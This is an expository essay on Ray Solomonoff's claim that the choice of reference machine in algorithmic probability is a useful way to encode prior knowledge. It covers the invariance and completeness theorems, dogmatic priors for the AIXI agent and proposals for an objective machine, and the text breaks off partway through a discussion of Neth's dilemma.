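# Solomonoff's claim that the subjectivity of the reference machine is a feature, not a bug

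## What Solomonoff claimed, and in which words

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) invented algorithmic probability, a method of prediction, in 1960. Its predictions depend on which computer or programming language one uses to measure the length of a program. Solomonoff came to regard this dependence as a virtue, because the choice of computer brings into the calculation what the predictor knew before seeing the data.

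Solomonoff's method grew out of a problem in statistics. Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, a set of probabilities for the competing hypotheses before any data come in, and revise it by Bayes's rule as the data arrive. The rule does not supply the prior. Solomonoff had attended the Chicago lectures of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to ground probability in logic. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome the shortcomings of Carnap's. He proposed giving a sequence of symbols a high prior probability if a short computer program can produce it.

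### The definition

The definition requires a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has suitable instructions. Almost all real computers and programming languages are universal. One of them has to serve as the standard for measuring programs, and this is the reference machine, M.

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff describes a machine, M, with an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. The input tape carries random bits, as if chosen by tossing a coin. M may print nothing, print a finite string and stop, print forever, or fall into an endless loop. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the probability that M's output begins with x.

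To calculate it, Solomonoff adds up the inputs that would do the job. He calls an input a code for x if it makes M's output begin with x. Most codes are wasteful, in that one can cut off the last bit and still have a code for x. A minimal code is one that stops working when it loses its last bit. Counting only minimal codes avoids counting the same run of coin tosses twice, since no minimal code is the beginning of another. Random bits will start with a particular code of length L with probability 2 to the power −L, so the total is

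$$P_M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-|S_i(x)|}$$

where $S_i(x)$ is the i-th minimal code for x and the bars stand for its length in bits. A 10-bit code adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit code about a millionth, which is how short programs come to count most. For prediction, one compares the two ways x could go on. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is $P_M(x1)$ divided by $P_M(x0)+P_M(x1)$, where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end.

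In *Algorithmic Probability*, a chapter in a Springer volume on information theory and statistical learning, Solomonoff (2009) gives an equivalent description of prediction as a weighted vote among all possible models. A model R is a program that assigns a probability to each next symbol given the earlier ones. Its vote has weight $2^{-|R|}\times S$, where S is the probability that R gave to the data already seen and |R| is the length of the shortest program for R on the machine M. S measures how well the model has predicted so far and is the same on every machine. The factor $2^{-|R|}$ is the prior. Changing M changes the priors, even when the data and the models stay the same. The subscript in $P_M$ marks this dependence.

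For example, a language with a single built-in instruction for "alternate 0 and 1" can describe the sequence 010101… in a few bits. Without that instruction, a language has to build the alternation from smaller parts, so the same model needs a longer program and gets less weight in the prediction.

### The invariance theorem

In his first report, of 1960, Solomonoff defined simplicity by the shortest description under "some sort of stipulated description method". An obvious worry is that someone else might stipulate a different method. His reply, now known as the invariance theorem, was that changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

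The proof takes a few lines. Let U be a universal machine and T any other machine. There is a fixed string r, in effect a translation program, that makes U behave like T: given r followed by p, U prints whatever T would print given p alone. Every code p for x on T therefore becomes a code for x on U once r stands in front of it, at a cost of |r| extra bits. Each term in T's sum has a counterpart in U's sum that is smaller by the factor $2^{-|r|}$, and so

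$$P_U(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-|r|}\,P_T(x)$$

for every string x. If T is universal as well, a translator running in the other direction gives the matching inequality, and the two probabilities stay within fixed factors of each other. (Strictly, U has to accept its translator as a prefix in this way. Gács and Vitányi call machines that do so "optimal" and state the result for them.)

To the founders of the subject, this seemed to solve an embarrassing problem. Gács and Vitányi list machine dependence among the problems Solomonoff had to address in his 1960 report, and they judge it the objection he handled most successfully there. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who reached similar ideas independently a few years later, took the central discovery to be that "the theory of algorithms enables us to eliminate this arbitrariness".

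Solomonoff stated the theorem more cautiously in his later work. In his last paper, he describes the value of $P_M$ as only "somewhat independent" of the machine. In the 2009 chapter, he grants that program lengths will not vary widely among the machines people are likely to consider, but adds that with small samples, which are common in artificial intelligence, the differences "can modify results considerably". Both remarks are compatible with the theorem, which establishes a constant without guaranteeing that it is small.

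### Completeness

The second result that the claim relies on is completeness. This is Solomonoff's word for the guarantee that prediction errors die out whenever the data come from a source that a program can describe. Suppose a source μ generates a sequence of bits at random, according to its own rules. At each step, take the probability that μ gives to a 1, subtract the probability that $P_M$ gives to a 1, and square the difference. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of these squares satisfies

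$$E_\mu\sum_{i}\Big(\mu(x_{i+1}{=}1\mid x_1\ldots x_i)-P_M(x_{i+1}{=}1\mid x_1\ldots x_i)\Big)^2\ \le\ \tfrac12\,k\ln 2\ \approx\ 0.35\,k$$

where k is the smallest number of bits in which M can describe μ. The bound holds however long the sequence runs.

Solomonoff's summary of his 1978 paper on convergence, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, shows most clearly where the bound comes from. For any computable source P there is a constant C such that the algorithmic probability of every string is at least C times the probability that P gives it, and the total expected squared error is then at most −½ ln C. A source that M can describe in k bits has a weight of at least $2^{-k}$ in the algorithmic probability, so C can be set to $2^{-k}$ and the bound becomes ½ k ln 2. This is the same kind of inequality as the one in the translation argument, with the description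 of the source in place of the translator.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of M affects the bound on prediction error. If a source takes 100 bits to describe on one machine, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. Each step at which the prediction is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,500 in total. On a second machine whose instruction set suits the source, the description takes 20 bits and the limit drops to about 700 steps. Predictions on both machines converge on the truth, and either machine may do better than its limit.

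Solomonoff also concluded that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols seen, because the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite. Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error falls smoothly. This condition is needed because the total error can be finite even with rare, isolated increases in error late in the sequence.

Completeness holds for every universal M, and Solomonoff's case depends on this. If some universal machines lacked it, adapting the machine to one's own knowledge would risk losing the method's best property. Because none do, Solomonoff can write that the choice of M lets us insert any prior information we have "and still retain completeness".

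In practice, one inserts prior knowledge into the reference machine by adding to a programming language. If one has strong ideas about which functions will be useful for a problem, one adds those functions to the machine's instruction set, which shortens the programs for models built from them. With vaguer ideas, one might add a broader set of instructions, such as a C++ library or parts of Mathematica. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff expects that if the additions turn out to be irrelevant, convergence will be slow but will still happen eventually.

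### The sayings about bugs and features

That last text is the Kolmogorov Lecture, the first in its series, which Solomonoff gave in 2003 at Royal Holloway, University of London. It is the closest thing to a source for the popular form of the claim. He said there that the dependence of the universal distribution (his other name for $P_M$) on the choice of machine "is not a Bug in the System — it, too ...".

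Solomonoff repeats the claim in the 2009 chapter with a different adjective. He explains subjectivity as the amount of personal experience that the statistician must put into the system, and calls it "a desirable feature of ALP, rather than a 'Bug'", where ALP is algorithmic probability. The third text, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, is the one people often have in mind, but its discussion of subjectivity does not contain the word "bug" and calls the subjectivity of algorithmic probability "a necessary feature". "The subjectivity of the reference machine is a feature, not a bug" is therefore a fair paraphrase. The contrast appears in Solomonoff's own words in the lecture and the chapter.

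Ray Solomonoff completed the third and latest text in late November 2009, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recalls in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a memoir of her husband. He died on December 7. The paper appeared with the proceedings of AGI-10, a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence. The list of *Lectures by Ray Solomonoff* on his website includes a 2010 talk in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explained the paper's main points.

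"Necessary" is a stronger word than "desirable", but Solomonoff's reasons make the choice of machine necessary only for someone who wants to use what they already know. In the lecture, he calls the choice a "necessary parameter" because it lets prior information in. In the last paper, he argues more specifically that an intelligent system needs subjectivity to carry its past experience over into new problems. Completeness doesn't require fitting the machine to the problem, since a machine fixed once and for all would also be complete. Most people who make predictions do want to use what they know, but this is a weaker kind of necessity than a theorem would establish.

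Solomonoff had a similar saying about a different property, incomputability. According to Grace Solomonoff, his "quotable quote" was "Incomputability — it's not a bug, it's a feature!" The saying also appears in the 2003 lecture, in the section before the one on prior information and the choice of machine, which explains the "too" in his remark about the machine.

No procedure can compute $P_M(x)$ exactly, because some inputs keep M running forever and there is no general way to tell which. Solomonoff counted this incomputability as a feature because any computable predictor must be incomplete. Given such a predictor, one can construct a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor's probabilities are then wrong by at least one half at every step, even though the rule that generates the sequence has a finite description.

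Solomonoff supports his remark about incomputability with a proof that completeness requires it. His remark about the reference machine has no such proof and is a judgment about what a prior is for. Someone could accept the first remark and still think that the second presents an unavoidable flaw as an advantage.

### A change of mind

Solomonoff writes in the 2009 chapter that for a long time he felt the dependence on the reference machine was "a serious flaw in the concept", and he looked for an "objective" universal device, free of any arbitrary choice. When he believed he had found one, he realized that he had "no use for it at all", because a machine fixed for all problems would leave him no way to put in his prior information.

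The earlier papers support this account, as far as they go. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) lists among the topics in its abstract how far Solomonoff's models of induction are independent of the exact Turing machine used. At that time he was looking for independence. By 1997, in the abstract of a paper on whether algorithmic probability solves the problem of induction, he held that the only argument that matters is whether a method gives good probabilities for future events, and that agreement with our intuitions about induction is a side issue. That view gave him little reason to value an objective machine for its own sake. His change of position was complete by 2003 at the latest.

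In that year's lecture he also distinguished two meanings of the word "universal". He used it to mean that errors converge to zero for every source with a finite description. The other meaning was that a single distribution can usefully serve for all problems, which he called a half truth. A single distribution will work everywhere, but poorly for most problems, with errors that take a very long time to die out. Good prediction usually requires a different universal distribution for each domain.

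Experts still present his achievement largely in terms of the second meaning. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, an introduction to the 1964 paper, credits Solomonoff with showing that a single universal distribution can replace any computable prior "with almost the same resulting predictions". The error bound is consistent with both descriptions. The total error over an unlimited sequence is finite, which justifies the "almost", but the bound has no practical value over the first few hundred symbols if the machine needs thousands of bits to describe the source. Solomonoff cared about this second situation because he wanted to build machines that learn from few examples.

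Solomonoff's last paper mentions the content of the invariance theorem in one sentence, as an interesting property of the definition, and does not return to it in the later section on subjectivity. It names no critics of the theorem, and the only person it names as having held an opposing view is Solomonoff himself, earlier in his career. Readers who cite him against people who find the theorem too weak, or against people who find it strong enough to make the choice of machine unimportant, are drawing that contrast themselves.

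## What mathematics proves about changing the machine

A reference machine can hold prior knowledge because the lengths of its programs determine prior probabilities. Suppose hypothesis A is that each bit in a string is a 1 with probability 0.9, and hypothesis B is that each bit is a fair coin toss. If describing A on machine M takes 10 bits and describing B takes 14, their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴, so A starts with 16 times the weight of B.

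Suppose someone has examined the coin and expects B. They can build a new machine, N, that first reads one bit of input. If that bit is 0, N runs B. If it is 1, N treats the rest of the input as M would. Specifying B now takes 1 bit, and specifying A takes 11, so the odds change from 16 to 1 in favor of A to 1,024 to 1 in favor of B. N is still universal, because it can do anything M can after reading a leading 1.

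If the person was wrong about the coin, N recovers quickly. Each 1 in the data is 1.8 times as probable under A as under B, so a run of twelve 1s multiplies the odds for A by about 1,157 and makes A more probable than B again. (Data from A include some 0s, so this typically takes about 19 bits.) The completeness bound, ½ k ln 2, expresses the same trade-off in terms of prediction error. Moving from M to N lowers the bound on the total expected squared error from 4.85 to 0.35 if B is true, and raises it only from 3.47 to 3.81 if A is true.

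That uneven trade-off is the best mathematical support for Solomonoff's claim, but it depends on the share of random inputs that B receives. N sends B half. In general, a designer can give B a share q and leave M the rest. Every other hypothesis then keeps a fraction 1 − q of its weight, and its error bound rises by −½ ln(1 − q).

| Share of random inputs reserved for B | Rise in the bound if A is true | Bound if B is true | Run of 1s needed to put A ahead |
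|---|---|---|---|
| none (machine M) | 0 | 4.85 | 0 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.0005 | 3.44 | 1 |
| 1/2 (machine N) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 12 |
| all but 2^−20 | 6.9 | almost 0 | 36 |

The bet in the last row is rash because, compared with an even split, it gains at most 0.35 if B is true and loses almost 6.6 if A is true. A small bet loses very little if it is wrong, so it suits someone with only a vague idea of what will be useful.

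No machine can give every hypothesis a short code. Since no code is the beginning of another, the codes' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. At most two hypotheses can have 1-bit codes, and at most 1,024 can have 10-bit codes. Every machine therefore gives some hypotheses shorter codes at the expense of others. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that a string is simple relative to a code in exactly the way that it is probable relative to a distribution.

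### Turning old data into a new machine

The designer of N built in an opinion about a coin, while Solomonoff, in his last paper, proposed building in the results of earlier problems. Given 100 induction problems, one would ideally look for a short code for the whole batch, but this can take very long. His shortcut is to solve the first problem with M and then change M into a machine M′ that treats the second problem exactly as M would have if given both problems. He writes that one can show such a machine exists, although constructing it exactly is "very time consuming". The printed paper has only the word "(reference)" where the source for this should be.

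A proof takes a few lines. Let x be the data of the first problem, and write the second problem's data after it. M′ runs M on its own input and watches what M prints. While M is printing x, M′ prints nothing. Once M has printed all of x, M′ copies out whatever M prints next. If M prints anything that departs from x, M′ stays blank for good. A random input therefore makes the output of M′ begin with a (nonempty) string y exactly when it would make the output of M begin with x followed by y:

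$$P_{M'}(y)=P_M(xy)$$

The predictions then agree as well, because

$$\frac{P_{M'}(y1)}{P_{M'}(y0)+P_{M'}(y1)}=\frac{P_M(xy1)}{P_M(xy0)+P_M(xy1)}$$

M′ is also universal, so the update preserves completeness. For any machine T, there is another machine that prints x and then does whatever T does. M can imitate that machine with the right translation program, and M′, given the same program, removes the x and leaves T's output.

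The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to x, which is Bayes's rule. In the coin example, A was 4 bits shorter than B on M. Observing twelve 1s adds about 10.2 bits to that advantage, so A is in effect about 14.2 bits shorter on the updated machine. Someone who saw only the updated odds could not tell whether the extra 10.2 bits came from twelve observations or from a designer's hunch.

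This M′ is easy to describe but slow to use, because almost all random inputs fail to reproduce x, and anyone who wants a prediction has to search again for those that succeed. Solomonoff presumably meant a machine built from the results of this search, which gives the successful models short codes directly. Computing such a machine would take the time he complained about, and he went on to use approximations.

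The construction strengthens his position in one respect, because M and the data together determine the predictions of M′. But the chain has to start with a machine that no earlier data produced. Solomonoff answered with an analogy to a newborn child, whose body already "expects" air to breathe and whose immune system is suited to certain kinds of threats. The analogy makes a starting bias look normal, but it gives a designer no way to choose one.

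### Which priors a machine can express

In the 2009 chapter, Solomonoff made the stronger claim that modified computer languages can express "any conceivable" prior. The representation theorem can be used to check this. Suppose we list all the models that some machine can produce from random input, including those that sometimes stop printing, and use a computable rule to give each one a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The weighted sum of the models is then the algorithmic probability for some universal machine. Conversely, every universal machine corresponds to such a set of weights, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing computable weights. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved the basic equivalence, and Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, showed that it still holds when the weights must be computable.

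So Solomonoff was nearly right. Anyone who can state their prior weights as a rule, and who gives every model some weight, can have a machine that embodies them. There are only countably many universal machines but uncountably many possible weightings, so most weightings have no machine, although nobody could write those down anyway. A more serious limitation is that every weight has to be positive. Solomonoff lists restricting the set of models as the most common way statisticians insert prior information, but a universal machine cannot exclude a model, only make its code very long. He could reply that excluding models destroys completeness, which is a good reply for models that might be true.

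Sterkenburg describes an odder exception. Suppose someone knows that the first n bits are fair coin tosses and has no idea what follows. The natural prior gives every string of up to n bits exactly its coin-toss probability. No universal machine produces that prior, because a universal machine stops early on some inputs, so the probabilities it gives to n-bit strings sum to slightly less than one. The natural prior still gives every computable source a positive share, so it is as complete as the priors that universal machines produce. The exception matters little in practice, because mixing in a tiny share of any universal prior yields a prior that a universal machine does produce.

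The theorem also removes some apparent reasons for preferring one machine to another. Hutter had argued that a particular set of weights, based on the shortest description of each model's number in the list, is optimal among all such mixtures. Sterkenburg proved that one can rewrite every universal mixture with weights that have the property this argument relied on, and he concluded that the optimality is meaningless. He also proved that Solomonoff's definition doesn't need a fair coin. Almost any other computable source of random bits yields the same collection of priors as the universal machine varies.

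Averaging over machines doesn't remove the subjectivity either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a method that puts a prior on the machines. If that prior covers all universal machines, the method yields only priors that ordinary Solomonoff induction already includes.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the invariance theorem with Lisp and Python and gives the usual explanation that the constant separating two languages may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. This is correct if one fixes the two languages first and then considers longer and longer strings. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the string first, the gap between two machines chosen afterwards can be any size. For example, given a million-bit string, a designer can build one machine that prints it after reading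 a single 0 and another that does nothing useful until it has read a billion 1s.

The same goes for probabilities. For two machines fixed in advance, the theorem guarantees only that the t-th roots of the probabilities they assign to the first t bits approach each other as t grows. Suppose one machine assigns a string of 10,000 bits a probability 2^100 times as high as the other does. The 10,000th root of that ratio is about 1.007, so by this measure the machines almost agree.

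The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two machines will eventually make the same predictions. It keeps the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a sequence within fixed limits, but the ratio can rise and fall within those limits forever. Whenever it changes, the machines must have assigned different probabilities to the latest bit. According to Sterkenburg, for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

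This seems to contradict *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), which defends Solomonoff's method and holds that the choice of machine stops mattering once there are enough data. Both positions are right, under different assumptions. If a computable source generates the data, then with probability 1 each machine's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. The troublesome sequences exist, but every computable source gives the whole set of them probability zero, so no program can print one. Rathmanner and Hutter's claim therefore holds if the world's data come from computable sources, but that assumption is itself prior knowledge.

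It also applies only to the ideal, incomputable predictor. Sterkenburg notes that two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when the source is computable. A working program therefore cannot rely on convergence to make up for a poor choice of machine.

The theorem does not give the size of the constant for sensible machines. Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of that size is negligible for a text the length of a novel but large for prediction from small samples. In the coin example, overcoming a 300-bit handicap would take 354 consecutive 1s. In the error bound, 300 bits add about 104, which allows about 10,400 predictions that are off by 0.1.

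The effect on the weights is exponential. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper about predictors trained to imitate the ideal one, calculates that if two machines differ by at most c bits, the prior weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4 to the power c. One factor of 2 to the power c comes from the code length and the other from rescaling the weights to add up to 1. At 100 bits the limit is about 10 to the power 60. These are upper limits, and switching between two real languages may change the weights much less on a given problem. They still support Solomonoff's admission that the machine matters when samples are small. His claim depends on this, because the choice of machine could not carry any knowledge if it made no difference.

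### When the predictor also acts

Everything so far concerns a predictor that only observes data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied how a bad machine affects AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, whose actions influence what it observes. AIXI places a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen machine can do AIXI lasting harm.

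Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history, such as "always pull the left lever". It then adds an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They give this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

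With ε = 0.01, the agent begins about 99% sure that deviating from the policy leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects less than 0.01 from deviating, and it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the 99%. An agent choosing among several levers can keep pulling any lever whose expected reward exceeds ε forever, however good the others are.

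Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs about 7 extra bits to imitate the original one when ε is 0.01. Those 7 bits would raise the limit on a pure predictor's total error by about 2.4, but the same change of machine can leave the agent pulling the wrong lever for its whole life.

A pure predictor can recover from a poor choice of reference machine because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. A hypothesis that starts with too much weight loses weight whenever a rival predicts better. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of the actions it avoids.

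The difference comes from planning ahead, not from the task of guessing bits. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will keep following that policy, even though tossing a coin would do better. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

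Even for pure prediction, the choice of machine may stop mattering too late to help. On a deterministic binary sequence, the number of wrong guesses is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for that sequence. If that program is longer than m bits on the chosen machine, the bound allows all of the first m guesses to be wrong.

Solomonoff's defense of subjectivity relies on completeness to correct a predictor whose prior knowledge was wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, so an agent of this kind has no guarantee of the same correction. One remedy is to make the agent explore. They cite a modified agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine it starts with. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it already predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

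## Arguments over an objective reference machine

Since a badly chosen machine can do an agent lasting harm, it is tempting to take the choice away from the user and fix one good machine for every problem. Solomonoff looked for such a machine for a long time, and his reason for giving up the search is his main argument for subjectivity. In the 2009 chapter, Solomonoff argues in roughly four steps:

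1. It is possible to predict without data, but not without prior knowledge.
2. In algorithmic probability, prior knowledge goes in through the choice of reference machine.
3. An objective machine is the same for every problem, so it leaves no place for prior knowledge.
4. An objective machine is therefore useless for prediction.

Solomonoff softens the last step of his argument almost immediately. He grants that anyone who values objectivity can use a default machine and a default way of encoding the data, but will lose accuracy by doing so. This leaves the more modest conclusion that a machine fitted to the problem predicts better than a default one, which is all that his two analogies support.

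Solomonoff compares two physicians. Physician A bases diagnoses on medical school, reading and years of treating patients. Physician B is "objective" and relies only on what medical schools universally accept, trying hard to exclude personal experience. Solomonoff says that as a lawyer he might prefer to defend B in court, but as a patient he would prefer A.

This is persuasive if A's experience is sound. A doctor who remembers a few striking recoveries after a useless treatment would do better to go by the book. The bigger problem for the argument about machines is that A's experience of patients and their outcomes is data, which a predictor can take into account on any machine. B's mistake is to ignore evidence, which an objective machine doesn't force anyone to do.

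The newborn child from Solomonoff's last paper also appears in the chapter, where it grows up to be a scientist. The child starts with just enough built-in information to learn to walk and communicate, then adds the solution of each problem to its tools for the next. The story supports the idea that nobody starts from nothing and that a good starting point for a new problem changes over a lifetime. It assumes that the starting equipment is sound, which is reasonable for an infant, because evolution tested it on a very long line of ancestors, but a programmer's choice of instruction set has had no such test.

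### Supplying prior knowledge as data

The weak step is the claim that an objective machine leaves no place for prior knowledge. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to include it without changing the machine. One can place the background knowledge y in front of the sequence of interest x and predict how the combined string yx continues. One can also give y to the machine as an extra input that programs may consult, so that the length of a hypothesis counts only the information y does not already supply. They recommend the prefix for past observations and the extra input for a partial theory that one strongly suspects is right.

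They consider the two methods "theoretically nearly equivalent". A program for yx has to print y first, which may take many bits, but every program still under consideration has to do the same, so these bits largely cancel out when one compares continuations.

Seeing more data can lower the error bound as much as any change to the reference machine could. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeats one complicated image forever, and the shortest description of that image is about a million bits long. The bound on total error starts at around a million. After one copy of the image, a program only has to repeat what it has already printed, so the bound on the remaining error drops to a small number. A machine with a built-in instruction for drawing that image would have had the small bound from the start.

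Solomonoff's own chapter contains a simpler example of prior knowledge as data. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating probabilities from counts, puts the chance of a 0 after n₀ zeros and n₁ ones at (n₀ + 1)/(n₀ + n₁ + 2). Solomonoff explains the added 1 and 2 as a "pre-corpus", imaginary earlier data containing one 0 and one 1, and notes that other pre-corpora give other priors. Suppose someone has crossed a street twice without getting hit. Laplace's rule puts the risk of the next crossing at 1 in 4, which is far too high. With a pre-corpus of 1 accident and 9,999 safe crossings, the same rule gives 1 in 10,002.

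So step 3 is false as stated. Under Solomonoff's own update from M to M′, keeping M and conditioning on the data gives the same predictions as switching to M′. His argument establishes that predictions have to draw on prior knowledge, but not that this knowledge has to be built into the machine.

The choice of machine still matters somewhat, because a machine has to interpret the prefix. A prefix that states in English that a coin is fair is no help on a machine that has no short way of decoding English. Rathmanner and Hutter answer this by making the prefix enormous, if necessary all of scientific knowledge, so that the choice of machine hardly affects what comes after it. That is plausible for an ideal predictor. But somebody still has to choose what goes into the prefix, and different choices may lead to different predictions. A practical learner would also have to search again, for every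 problem, for programs that fit the prefix. Solomonoff wanted to build learning machines, so this was a good reason for him to change the machine instead.

### Attempts to remove the choice

Other researchers have tried to find an objective machine, or an objective way of averaging over machines. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, began with the observation that contrived machines are hard to imitate. Suppose a doctored machine prints a particular string of a million random bits if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs an ordinary machine on the rest of its input. It can imitate the ordinary machine after reading one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the doctored one.

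Müller turned this asymmetry into a random walk that can start at any universal machine. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit. It then handles the rest of its input like some machine, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights. Doctored machines would get very little weight, and the weighted average of the algorithmic probabilities would not depend on any particular machine.

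The walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution over machines. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits and then behaves like the next machine, unless all i bits are 0, in which case the walk returns to a fixed universal machine. The chance of moving on is ½ at the first machine, ¾ at the second, ⅞ at the third, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never returning.

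His other proof suggests that a better-designed walk would not help. Renaming every machine's output strings in some computable way, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s, doesn't change which machines can imitate which, so a string and its new name must have the same probability. Because renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, infinitely many strings would have to share one probability, which could only be zero. Müller did find smaller families of machines on which the walk settles down. In one of them, a certain pattern of input bits resets every machine to a fixed one. But someone has to choose the pattern and the fixed machine, and renaming the outputs of the whole family produces another family that is equally justified.

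Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence must fail, though he argues for this rather than proving it as a theorem. He gives the example of describing a box of gas. One person lists the positions of the particles before their velocities, another does the reverse, and no fact about the gas makes either format correct. Counting an elaborate renaming against a machine would not solve the problem, because measuring how elaborate it is requires a reference machine, which the method was supposed to provide. I think the argument strongly supports Solomonoff's view that a choice is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to think the choice is useful.

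Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, answers Solomonoff directly by proposing the physical universe as the reference machine. Every stored bit takes up space, so he replaces the length of a program with the volume of a physical device. The complexity of a message x is

$$C_V(x)=\min\{V(M)\mid M\to x\}$$

where M is any device that emits x, for example as a series of photons whose frequencies stand for letters, and V(M) is its volume. In its favor, this makes doctored machines pay for their contents, because a device that prints a million random bits on demand has to store them somewhere.

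However, Özkural's proposal still requires several choices. To turn volumes into probabilities, he gives each device a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda V}$, where λ sets how strongly the prior favors small devices. He suggests measuring volume in Planck units, the natural units of physics, and calls λ = 1 the unbiased choice, though he allows that a smaller value may be preferable. A cubic nanometer holds about 2 × 10⁷⁷ Planck volumes, so with λ = 1, a device one cubic nanometer larger than its rival gets a prior weight smaller by a factor of more than e to the power 10⁷⁷. No one could collect enough data to overcome that, and physics doesn't supply a better value for λ. Özkural also offers six alternative measures based on energy and action (energy multiplied by time). And someone still has to decide which photon frequency stands for which letter, which is Müller's renaming problem again.

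Özkural also agrees with Solomonoff that prior knowledge is needed. He writes that problems at everyday scales would be infeasible without it, and he adds it through a memory bank that the universal machine can consult. The memory bank is much like Rathmanner and Hutter's extra input. His proposal therefore makes the machine objective but keeps the subjectivity in the memory bank.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* computes the kind of average that Müller wanted, but leaves the weights open:

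$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal H(U_i)$ is the weight of machine $U_i$. After seeing a set of sequences, one multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave them. Suppose the machine that generated the data started with a weight of 1/1,024. The average then needs fewer than 10 extra bits to encode the whole dataset, compared with using the true machine from the start. This limit is the same for a thousand sequences as for a billion, so the number of extra bits per sequence shrinks toward zero. With a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be 1,000 bits.

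The choice of machine has become a choice of weights, as the paper acknowledges. For example, given two machines with equal weight, one can build a third that reads one bit to decide which of them to imitate. Its algorithmic probability is exactly the average of theirs.

The method has an advantage over the prefix approach when the background knowledge is a collection of separate sequences. Joining them into one string adds accidental information, such as alphabetical order, which a predictor may treat as a pattern. Averaging over machines ignores the order. In support, the paper cites a 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which language models did better when training kept them from looking back across document boundaries.

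Another response is to keep the choice of machine and disregard whatever depends on it. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory that Müller defends, in which algorithmic probability gives the objective chance of what an observer will experience next. Only statements that hold for every universal machine count as predictions of the theory. One such prediction is that after a very long run of 1s, another 1 is nearly certain. After only five 1s, the probability of another varies from machine to machine, so the theory doesn't predict it. The theory has no exact rule for how long a string has to be. The paper compares this to physics calculations that are valid when some quantity is "small", which physicists use successfully without defining the word.

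This policy makes sense for a theory of objective chance, since a chance shouldn't depend on what anyone knows. But it would be a poor one for Solomonoff, who wanted a usable probability after five symbols, because it discards the predictions for which he thought the choice of machine was most valuable.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's method often answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that predictions on different machines converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the predictions, defenders usually reply that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies don't work together.

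Neth's argument starts from the sequence Solomonoff used to show that a computable predictor is incomplete. Neth traces this construction to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The predictor gives each new bit of the sequence a probability of at most ½, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Another computable predictor may give the same sequence a positive probability. The standard convergence theorem applies only if both predictors assign probability zero to the same outcomes, so it does not guarantee that these two will converge. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in such a case, at least one of the predictors must assign a positive probability to shared evidence pushing them toward maximal disagreement.

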